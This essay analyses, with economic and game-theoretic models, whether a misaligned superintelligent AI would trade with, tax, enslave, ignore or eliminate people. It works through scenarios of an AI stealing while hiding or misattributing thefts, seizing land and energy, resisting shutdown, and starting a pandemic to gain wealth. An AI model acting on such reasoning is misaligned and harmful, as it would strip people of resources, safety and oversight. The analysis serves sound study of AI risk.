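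Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes the same process in terms of compute. Once AI can do a job, a firm can either hire a person or buy enough compute to do the same work. Firms buy compute if the person costs more, but if the person costs less, they compete to hire people and use their compute for something else, which pushes wages up. Pay therefore settles at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. In the designs-and-deliveries example, an hour of a person's work replaces six minutes of AI time, which is worth 10 designs. If many AIs competed for the person, the wage would be 10 designs an hour, and adding a million more AI workers would not raise it.

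Restrepo's basic model conflicts with Smith's claim that AI's time becomes more and more valuable. In the model, compute becomes less valuable as it accumulates, until each additional unit adds a constant amount to output. The economy keeps growing with the supply of compute, but wages stop growing. They can grow again if AI also does scientific research, because in Restrepo's equations better technology then raises the value of a worker's hour along with everything else. Korinek and Suh find a similar benefit from automated research.

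Even then, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^28 for eight billion people, and cites an estimate that the economy's computers could eventually reach 10^54. If pay followed computing capacity, all wages combined would be less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

Some work might never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or design, which doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may be left to people. Fortune (2026) reports this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling this an intriguing possibility for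 much of today's work. These jobs wouldn't pay well in any case. Firms leave them to people because so many workers compete for them that wages stay below the cost of the compute needed to automate them.

### How "collapse" and "higher wages" can both be right

Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher after AGI than before, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, moving them there would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so the average wage in the AI economy must be at least as high as in the zone.

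The two results use different starting points. Restrepo's earlier economy has workers but no compute or other machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. This counts as a collapse because people today work with a lot of equipment and earn much more. So both models are consistent with a large fall from present wages.

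Restrepo's argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI needs land and energy, and it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this matters less than it seems, partly because AI would help expand their supply, and partly because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. But those rents would not help people who own no land, and landowners would lose them if an AI took the land.

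Ownership matters just as much in Korinek and Suh's model, where a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, the household's other income rises sharply. If a misaligned AI owned the machines, people would have only the collapsed wage. A single AI might not pay even that, because both models assume that employers compete for workers. Mohseni points out that people who all offer the same thing to one buyer bid down each other's pay.

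### Would people pay for work done by people?

A common reply is that some customers will always want a person to do the work. Mohseni reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believes people have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. Korinek and Suh call the jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even after machines could do every job.

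Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if the AI alternative were good enough. An AI therapist might match the best in the world, know the patient perfectly and never get tired, and few parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it came from an AI. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so where customers are paying for a human performance. Chess programs have been stronger than any player for many years, and people still pay to watch the human champions.

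But work that people do for each other can support them only if at least one of them also has income from outside, such as rent, a share in the AI's profits or payments from a government. If a barber and a singer pay each other 5 designs a week, both have jobs, but together they have no more designs than before, and they still have to buy food grown with land and energy that an AI would like to use. An AI indifferent to people would provide outside income only in return for something it wanted.

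### What the theorem can establish

If Ricardo's assumptions hold and hiring costs little, an AI can gain from human work whenever the two sides differ in what they give up to do each job. This gives the AI an instrumental reason to hire people even if they aren't better than AI at anything. But *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a forum post, points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

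Mohseni's reply to Smith relies on the same gap. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what the AI produces, but to live as well as they did before AI, they need what they add to be worth more than the resources that such a life requires. In the example, the person adds at most 10 designs an hour. If living as before requires resources worth 12 designs an hour, the AI would not pay a high enough wage, although it would still benefit from hiring the person for less than 10.

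The theorem also compares trade only with having no dealings at all, but a strong enough AI has other choices, such as taking the plot for another AI worker. Trading at half a design per delivery gains it 5 designs for each hour the person works. It could gain up to 100 designs an hour by taking the plot, minus the cost of the chips and of removing the person.

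## When would an AI gain more by force than by trade?

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong compares what an AI could gain by trading with people to what it could gain by taking their resources. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos.

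Armstrong supposes that the person could make 100 videos a day and that the universe lasts only one day. The AI would then try to seize the person's energy even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. This figure leaves out what the AI would lose if the attempt failed. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while success would bring it 50,000 videos. If failure ended the trade, the AI would need a chance of more than one in 1,000 for force to be the better choice, which is still very low. If it also lost enough energy for 50,000 videos, it would need slightly better than even odds.

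Most countries trade with weaker neighbours instead of invading them, but Armstrong doubts that this is good evidence of how an AI would behave. Countries rarely have as extreme an advantage at everything as an AI might. Most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would struggle to rebuild and put to use, and governments have to worry about war damage and public opinion. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but won't make them any safer.

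Thompson examines what could provide that protection using four games between people who own zinc and an AI that wants it. Each game leaves people in a weaker position than the one before.

| What people can do | The AI's choices | The AI's payoffs, best first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | Trade or steal | Unpunished theft; trade; punished theft | Trade, if punishing costs people less than the theft |
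| Move to a rival AI | Trade, steal or skim | Stealing; skimming; what it can take after people leave; trade | Skimming, if the AI is patient enough |
| Nothing | Trade, steal or tax | Stealing; taxing; what it can take after people cut production; trade | Taxation, if the AI is patient enough |
| Refuse to produce a surplus | Trade, steal or ignore | Stealing a surplus; trade; ignoring people; stealing when there is no surplus | Payment in advance, if the AI is patient enough |

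Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are invented.

### When people can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Suppose trade is worth 30 to the AI, unpunished theft 100, and punished theft −50.

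Whether the AI buys the zinc or steals it depends on whether it expects people to punish the theft. If they would lose 80 from the theft and 20 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 120 from punishing it, perhaps because they would have to shut down a power grid they also use, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. The same reasoning applies if the AI wants labour or political power, or if it uses fraud or blackmail instead of force.

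In Thompson's game the AI knows whether people will punish it. With the numbers above, an AI that was unsure would steal if it put the chance of punishment below about 47%. So an AI that was good at hiding its thefts, or at making them look like someone else's, might start stealing long before it could defeat a government.

### When people can leave

In the second game, the AI is strong enough to undo or evade any punishment. But equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can still trade or steal, but it can also skim, which means taking some of the zinc and leaving people enough to make them stay. The game repeats indefinitely.

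People do best if the AI trades with them. They do less well if they stay while it takes some of what they have, worse if they leave, and worst if they stay while it takes everything. They therefore tolerate the AI taking some, but leave for good if it takes everything. The AI can either gain a lot once and have poorer years afterward, or gain a moderate amount every year. If it cares enough about later years, it takes only some.

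Threatening to leave for a rival AI works only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. If the AIs agreed not to compete, people would have nowhere better to go. The threat is also stronger when the AI wants people's work than when it wants their land, because miners can take their skills with them but not the ore. An AI that could dig the ore itself would lose little if they left.

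### When people are trapped

In the third game, one AI is dominant and people can't escape it. Only the AI has a choice. It can trade with people, steal everything they have, or tax them lightly enough that they keep producing. People do best under trade and worst under theft.

Thompson takes the argument for taxation from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to roving bandits who robbed them and left. People have little reason to produce anything that roving bandits will take. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves away can collect more by taking only part of what people make, because they then have a reason to make more. Olson calls the settled bandit's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

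Whether an AI would act on such an interest depends on how it values the future. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit of gain a year from now. Let S be the one-off gain from seizing everything, T the yearly tax, and s what the AI can take each year after people have lost their reason to produce. Taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and seizing everything is worth

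S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging, the AI does at least as well by taxing if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, so the AI taxes. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110, so it seizes. The AI would have to be very impatient to seize, since a factor of 0.67 means valuing 150 next year the same as 100 now.

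Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But an AI that could last for centuries might still expect to lose control of its territory soon. If it thought that rivals or its makers had a 40% chance of removing it each year, its discount factor could be no higher than 0.6, and it would seize everything now. Olson finds the same pattern among human rulers. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and kings with insecure thrones have often done this.

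Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because they would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI would also be more inclined to seize than to tax. The warning matters only if the AI can already seize everything, and a short-sighted AI may be less likely to gain that ability.

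### What a patient AI would leave people

An AI that taxes people still takes as much from them as it can over time. Suppose untaxed people would produce 160 a year and output falls in proportion to the tax rate, reaching zero at 100%. At a rate of 50%, they produce 80, the AI takes 40 and they keep 40. At 75%, they produce 40 and the AI gets only 30. The AI chooses 50% because that rate raises the most, and people live on a quarter of what they would have had without it.

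An AI that taxed people would also have a reason to pay for some public services. At a tax rate of 50%, it gets half of any extra output, so it will pay for anything that raises output by more than twice the cost. If a clinic costs 10 and raises output by 25, the AI gets back 12.5 and builds it. If the clinic raises output by only 15, the AI gets back 7.5 and doesn't build it, though people who kept all their output would have gained by paying for it themselves. The AI would not pay to care for people who were too old or ill to work again, unless this affected how hard others worked.

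Olson compares a settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. As in the earlier comparison with farming, the bandit looks after his subjects only as long as he gains from it.

Real dictators have often done worse than the theory predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether settled bandits are much better than roving ones, because Olson treats settled bandits as something like profit-maximisers, which rulers such as Stalin and Mao were not. An AI with a single goal might fit Olson's description better, but it would be maximising progress towards its own goal. If it thought people might revolt, it could have reason to keep them poor and scattered, even if they then produced less.

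Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate or promising a fair hearing before it took anything. People who trusted the limits would invest more, so the AI would have more to tax. However, Olson points out that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise, because the autocrat can overrule any judge. People would therefore trust the limits only if they believed that the AI would always gain more from keeping its promise than from breaking it.

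Thompson also assumes that taxing always brings the AI more than trading. This may not hold for skilled work, because people who are paid may work better than people who are taxed. If trade were worth 50 a year to the AI and a tax only 40, even an all-powerful AI would choose to trade.

### When the AI has one chance to take

In the fourth game, the AI gets only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same area, so it has no reason to leave people anything for next year. This time people move first, and they can produce either a large surplus or just enough to live on. The AI then decides whether to trade with them, steal from them or ignore them.

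Suppose that stealing a surplus is worth 100 to the AI, trading is worth 50, ignoring people is worth 30, and stealing from people who have no surplus is worth 10. Ignoring people is worth something because the AI can use its time and energy elsewhere. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it. People expect this, so they produce only enough to live on, which leaves the AI with nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they make it.

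An AI that pays in advance has to wait for the zinc, so it values the trade at only β × 50, where β is its discount factor over the waiting period. In general it pays if

β ≥ I/E,

where I is its payoff from ignoring people and E its payoff from trade. With these numbers the threshold is 30/50, or 0.6. At 0.8 the deal is worth 40 and the AI pays. At 0.5 it is worth 25 and the AI ignores them.

Once people have been paid, they deliver what they were paid for, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. They do best if the AI pays them, less well if it ignores them, and worst if it steals their surplus. Being ignored leaves them better off when they have a surplus to consume than when they have none.

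The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which studied west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. The caravans controlled the supply of guns, and the villagers could neither outfight them nor easily move away. The villagers kept their stocks low and asked for payment before supplying goods. A traveller reported that traders who paid in advance waited months or even years for their goods. By the end of the century, legal exports from inland producers through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year.

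Credit also gave the traders a reason to keep villagers alive and to protect them from other caravans, because a dead villager couldn't repay a debt. Villagers usually received goods they soon used up, such as tobacco and alcohol, which helped them because traders couldn't take the payment back. An AI that paid people with access to computing power could cancel that access at any time, so people would do better to ask for food or medicine.

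But credit did little to protect villagers from traders who wanted slaves. Villagers could leave rubber in the trees until somebody had paid for it, but they couldn't keep themselves out of traders' reach that way. Leeson finds few mentions of traders giving credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, and many in the second half. Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock were also hard to protect with credit, so they charged visiting traders a tribute. The tribute didn't stop attacks, but payments from peaceful traders helped cover losses to violent ones.

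People would therefore have some power over an AI that wanted things they had yet to make, such as next year's zinc or new research, because they could refuse to produce them. Refusing to produce would give them much less power over an AI that wanted their land, their power stations or the ore in the ground. The caravans needed villagers to gather the rubber, but an AI with mining robots could dig up the zinc without paying anyone.

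### Would a slave-owning AI look after its workers?

Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the third game, in which the AI owns people's output and doesn't pay them a market wage. A patient AI would give its workers food, healthcare and education as far as these increased what it could get from them over time. It would also avoid torture that reduced their output. Thompson concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

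This leaves out profitable cruelty. An AI would have reason to use threats and beatings if the extra work they forced out of people was worth more than the expense, as many human slave-owners did. It might also deny workers any education that would help them organise or escape.

The claim about healthcare depends on what it costs to replace a worker. Suppose a worker falls ill, and treatment costing 50 would give the AI three more years of work worth 30 a year after upkeep. Ignoring discounting, treatment gains the AI 40, so it would pay. But if it could get the same work from a new worker for 20, it would gain 70 by letting the sick one die and replacing them. An owner that can replace workers cheaply has little reason to keep its current ones healthy, even if it is very patient.

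An AI also has no reason to enslave people who produce too little. Olson suggests that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them. If machines made human work nearly worthless, slavery would become unprofitable for the same reason, but the AI might still want the land people lived on.

### When patience stops protecting people

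According to Thompson, people face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But the third game gives the AI no way to replace people, so after it seizes everything, it depends on what they still produce, which is 10 a year in the example.

Suppose instead that the AI can seize everything and then run machines on the same land. Assume at first that the machines cost nothing to build. If they yield R a year, R replaces s, and the AI taxes only if δ is at least (S − T)/(S − R). With S at 100 and T at 40, this threshold rises quickly as R increases.

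| Yearly yield from machines | Discount factor needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | No discount factor below 1 is high enough |

Once machines yield as much as the tax, the AI does better by seizing everything, however patient it is, because it gains more in the first year and loses nothing later.

If machines are expensive, patience can make an AI more dangerous. Suppose machines yield 50 a year, but removing people and building the machines costs 250. At a discount factor of 0.9, replacing people is worth 300 to the AI and taxing them is worth 400, so it taxes them. At 0.99, replacing them is worth 4,800 and taxing them is worth 4,000, so it replaces them. With these numbers, an AI with a discount factor below 0.67 seizes everything, one between 0.67 and 0.95 taxes people, and one above 0.95 replaces them, because it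 cares enough about the distant future to accept the initial cost. Thompson expects a very long life to make an AI gentle, but in this case it would lead the AI to remove people. If the cost of removing people and building the machines fell from 250 to 150, even an AI with a discount factor just above 0.9 would replace them.

Thompson expects people to remain worth taxing because an AI's processing power could be put to more valuable use than mining zinc. Like Smith's case for human work, this argument depends on computing power staying scarcer than the land and energy that people and machines both use. A mining robot might also need very little computing power. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own measure of value.

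Payment in advance fails in a similar way. If the AI learns to get zinc more cheaply elsewhere, its payoff from ignoring people rises. Once that payoff reaches 50, the same as the payoff from trade, an AI that discounts the future at all won't pay in advance. Thompson's game then ends with people living at subsistence level and the AI ignoring them, but only because the AI in the game cannot take their land.

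Punishment is different because it doesn't depend on people being useful. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, replacing people gains the AI 800 more than taxing them. If people could be sure of destroying equipment worth 1,000 in response, the AI would keep taxing them. But Mohseni points out that the damage people can do has to grow with what the AI can produce. If the machines yielded 500 a year instead of 50, replacing people would gain the AI over 45,000 more than taxing them, and the loss of 1,000 would not deter it.

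## Would an AI leave people alone, and would that be safe for them?

An AI that could get everything it wanted without people might have no more to do with them than people have with ants. A common reply to the hope that advanced AI would trade with people is "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace (2023) argues that this reply is based on a mistake about why people don't trade with ants. A colony could do plenty of work that people would pay for, so the reason is not that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything to offer.

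### What ants could do for people

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, look for smoke inside a wall, or dig a tunnel for a pipe under a garden. They could chase other insects off crops, and farmers have used them for this since about AD 400. They could also stay out of kitchens, which would save people the trouble of killing them. People can get almost none of this by force, because destroying a colony gives them only its dirt and crumbs.

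Grace estimates the cost of having ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and the floor probably collects less than 50 grams of crumbs. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 buys less than nine minutes. The ants would be cheaper unless a person could sweep the whole floor in that time.

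According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to clean or that payment will follow, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. But Grace also points out that ants can do things people can't, while AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She thinks people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it could do all their jobs.

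### What people do with more useful animals

Dogs and bees are a harder case for Grace's explanation. Dogs understand instructions and rewards, but people rarely bargain with them. People own dogs, and over thousands of years they have bred wolves into animals that want to guard sheep. Beekeepers also breed their bees, calm them with smoke and take their honey. The bees get a hive and often sugar syrup to replace the honey, but the beekeeper sets the terms.

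People also replace useful animals when they find something better. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to make anything more useful from the same materials. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows might fall as the number of horses did. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. That would take far more control over matter than anyone has today, but a robot that did people's work with less energy and space would be enough to end the trade.

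Being able to communicate makes trade with an AI possible, but it doesn't make trade the AI's best option. Unlike dogs, people can negotiate, go on strike and take an employer to court. These abilities could get people better terms from an AI that needed them, but they would also give it another reason to prefer machines.

### Why a cheap worker may not be worth hiring

A worker whose wage is less than the cost of using a machine can still cost more overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can replace a broken pump in one hour at a cost of 50, while a person would take ten hours and charge 20. Instructing the person and checking the work costs the AI another 10. A 1% chance that the person sabotages equipment worth 1,000 adds an expected loss of 10. The person is still cheaper, at 40. But if the plant can't run without the pump and each idle hour costs 2, the nine extra hours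 add 18, which brings the person's total to 58 and makes the robot cheaper. The AI would then hire the person only for 12 or less.

Waiting for a person to answer would be a bigger problem for a faster AI. If an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour would give it as much thinking time as a person gets in about six weeks. It could work on something else in the meantime, but anything that depended on the answer would have to wait.

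Greater ability would reduce some of the other transaction costs. A more capable AI could write clearer instructions, give the same ones to a million workers and check the results with cheap cameras. Grace adds that the two sides wouldn't need to share many concepts, since just telling ants to go elsewhere or be killed would be a useful trade. Transaction costs would therefore exclude people first from work that needs quick replies or involves expensive equipment, and would matter less for self-contained jobs such as picking fruit.

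### What the Earth's sunlight would cost

An AI that employed nobody might still leave people alone, since the solar system is so large that the AI could seemingly find everything it needed elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote his essay on sunlight in reply to this idea. He imagines superintelligent AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and asks how much energy they would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

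The gap has to let through the light that would fall on the Earth's disc. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the Earth's share of all sunlight is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI wouldn't give up even this share of its energy unless doing so served one of its goals.

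One commenter objects that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times as much as $77. But Arnault chose those causes, and his fortune would cover more than two billion different purchases of $77, so we can't infer from his wealth alone that he will make any particular one. An AI that gives people no weight would have no reason to accept even a small loss for their sake, and it would close the gap as long as the extra collectors produced more than building them used up. Soares makes the same argument about living things, which an AI could burn for fuel while also using sunlight. By his rough recollection, burning everything on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. An indifferent AI would have no reason to refuse even that small gain.

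An AI with a modest goal might never build on this scale. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. People would then be safe only if every later AI had an equally modest goal, or if developers stopped building new ones.

The Earth could also become uninhabitable for people long before anyone enclosed the Sun. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If machines on the Earth's surface doubled that rate every year, after six or seven years their waste heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as human greenhouse gases do now.

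### Could a very slight concern for people be enough?

The researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an AI would give up some resources by sparing people, but thinks the loss is small enough for very weak motives to outweigh it. In comments on Soares's essay, he guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and human societies spend more than that on many minor concerns, including the welfare of animals and strangers. An AI with complicated preferences might care about people at least that much. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%. Shulman agreed with nearly all of this.

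Such concern wouldn't be an instrumental reason, but it could decide what happens if the AI has so little to gain from displacing people. Shulman also mentioned some instrumental reasons that might be enough, such as scientific interest in people and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react to their destruction. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that an AI might spare people to show other AIs, using few resources, that it could be trusted. Another replies that those AIs might not think people are owed good faith.

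How much an AI would have to care about people to keep them alive depends on what it would have to give up. An AI willing to give people a trillionth of the Sun's output would not leave the Earth its sunlight, which is about 450 times that amount. But people might still survive in artificial habitats after losing the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is more than 400 times that.

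The AI could lose much more from delay than from giving up energy. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. If the AI had a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything that followed by about 0.08%, over 800,000 times as much as a loss of one billionth. Slight concern for people would then protect them only if the AI cared almost nothing about delay, or could expand from the Moon and asteroids without waiting. Competition would also give the AI a reason to avoid delay. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a conflict between AIs in which a lead of a few days could decide the winner.

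Soares doubts that an AI would care about people at all. He thinks that getting it to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. It might also care about the wrong thing. An AI that valued some pattern of activity in human brains could run that pattern on chips and have no use for the rest of the person. A 2024 forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, describes the dispute as unresolved. Christiano's estimate of the resources needed to spare people is easier to defend than any estimate of how likely an AI is to care, because nobody has observed the preferences of a superintelligence.

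### If an AI no longer needs people, does it have less reason to harm them?

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, gives a more hopeful account that doesn't depend on AIs caring about people. Barnett argues that people become less of an obstacle as they become less important to the economy, and compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Because they don't have that power, others have little to gain from harming them, however easy it would be.

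Barnett considers the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which die when somebody clears a forest without meaning them any harm. He doubts that AIs would treat people this way. But hunter-gatherers' lack of power made them less of a threat without making their land less valuable, and they have often lost that land to farmers, loggers and miners who had no quarrel with them.

There may also be a dangerous period before people become irrelevant. In the discussion below Barnett's essay, a critic describes an AI whose contract leaves part of the work to people who manage it badly. The AI expects to double its wealth if they fall ill and die, and thinks it has a 40% chance of being caught if it starts a pandemic. The critic thinks it would start one. Barnett expects the fear of retaliation to deter AIs in the near term, and expects that in the long run people will be too unimportant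 to bother harming. But people could lose the ability to retaliate while they still owned land, voted and managed contracts, and an AI would then have something to gain by removing them and little to fear.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI could get everything it wanted without using anything people had, people would be no worse off than before AI, even if no deal was ever made. But an AI with an insatiable goal would want people's land, energy and materials, and it could get these by outbidding them. Smith admits this danger for energy. People could then lose the resources they live on without anyone attacking them or stealing from them.

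Barnett thinks that even in less-than-ideal scenarios people could have something like a comfortable retirement, because AI would make the economy so much larger. Mohseni replies that growth would make it easier for an indifferent AI to support people but wouldn't give it any reason to do so. Mohseni also accepts that people who care only about consumption would take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm them. But even an AI with a limited goal might resist people who also want to be able to correct it.

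### What could people pay an indifferent AI with?

Thompson suggests that even if an AI didn't need people, they might pay it to limit the harm it did as a side effect of its work. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose hot water from an AI's power station ruins a fishery worth 100 a year to people, and cooling the water first would cost the AI 40 a year. Both sides would gain if people paid the AI between 40 and 100 a year to cool it. Thompson adds that the deal has to be cheap enough to write and enforce, and that greater harm gives people a stronger reason to find a way to pay.

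A stronger reason to buy sunlight from an AI wouldn't give people the means to pay for it. Yudkowsky compares buying that sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault for an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Money would be useful to the AI only if it could buy something the AI wanted and couldn't get for less. People could offer land or ore, but an AI that didn't respect their ownership could take these without trading. Their work would be worth buying only while it cost the AI less than using machines.

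Humans might also offer to move out of the way, as Grace imagines ants leaving a house in return for a plate of honey. The AI would pay no more than removing them by force would cost. If better machines cut that cost from 20 to 2, the most humans could get would fall from just under 20 to just under 2. Moving might cost them far more than that, and they would need somewhere to go.

Paying for restraint could also encourage threats. Once an AI knew that people would pay it to cool the water, it would have a reason to plan more power stations beside fisheries. Even a successful deal would leave people worse off than if the AI had never come, because they would be paying for clean water they used to have for free.

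### Would an AI ignore people who could stop it?

An AI that wanted nothing people owned might still pay close attention to what they could do. At first, people would control its power supply and could switch it off, so hiding, obeying or making itself useful would be safer for the AI than ignoring them. Later, it might be able to stop them from switching it off, but they could still try to build another AI. Soares argues that humanity alone may be too weak to challenge a superintelligence, but that a second superintelligence could challenge it.

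Even a very small risk of this kind could matter more to the AI than the resources people use. If people left free had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took half of everything the AI had, the AI's expected loss would be 5 parts in ten million. That is about 1,100 times what it would lose by leaving people the Earth's sunlight. The actual chance might be far lower, because an AI with a long lead could probably outgrow any rival or detect it early.

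Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever people built next. Shulman disagrees, arguing that even several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person's body uses. An AI could also take away people's chip factories and leave their farms alone. If Shulman is right about the energy use, the AI could remove the threat without killing anyone, but people would have to live under constant guard, without the means to build advanced computers.

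## How would the gains from trade be divided between people and a stronger AI?

If both sides gain from a deal, there is usually a range of terms that both would accept. In the earlier example of a person living on a plot of land, the AI could offer any wage between 10 and 65. At 11 nearly all the gain goes to the AI, and at 64 nearly all of it goes to the person. Economists use the term "bargaining problem" for the question of where in such a range two parties will settle.

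### Nash's answer

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived an answer from a few general assumptions about how the two sides behave. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get if talks failed. In Nash's solution, they settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. The product is small if either side gains almost nothing, so both get something.

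At a wage of w, the person gains w − 10 compared with failed talks. The AI would keep 90 − w after the cost of dealing with the person, but could get 25 by clearing the land instead, so it gains 65 − w. The product of these gains, (w − 10)(65 − w), is largest at a wage of 37.5, halfway between 10 and 65. Each side then gains 27.5, but the person had 50 before the AI came and is now 12.5 worse off. If the AI had nothing to gain from force or from clearing the land, failed talks would leave the person with 50 and the AI with nothing. The same rule would then give a wage of 70 for the same work.

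*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. Suppose the AI could also threaten to wreck the person's tools if talks failed, leaving the person with 0 instead of 10 and itself with 20 instead of 25. The wage would fall from 37.5 to 35, and the AI would never have to carry out the threat. Under this rule, a threat improves a party's terms if the other side believes it and carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the party making it. If instead the person could threaten to do 15 worth of damage to the AI while losing 5 themselves, the wage would rise from 37.5 to 42.5.

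The halfway split assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. Later versions of the theory give each side a weight. If the AI's bargaining power is p, a number between 0 and 1, the two sides settle on the wage that maximises

(w − 10)^(1−p) × (65 − w)^p.

The person then gets 10 plus a fraction 1 − p of the 55 to be shared. At p = 0.9, the wage is 15.5. Patience is one source of bargaining power. A person with a week's food left will accept worse terms than one with a full barn, and an AI with plenty of electricity can wait for a person's food to run out.

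### A model of people and AI

Mohseni applies this theory to all people on one side and all AI systems on the other. The theory applies even if the two sides never formally negotiate, provided that each can affect how well the other does and that the way they share resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

There is one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

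1 − e^(−sx),

which rises with their share but more and more slowly, and never reaches 1. The number s is how productive resources are in people's hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. This is their no-interaction baseline. AI technology then makes people more productive. Suppose it raises s to 10. A share of 0.1 now gives people the same 0.632 that the whole unit gave them before.

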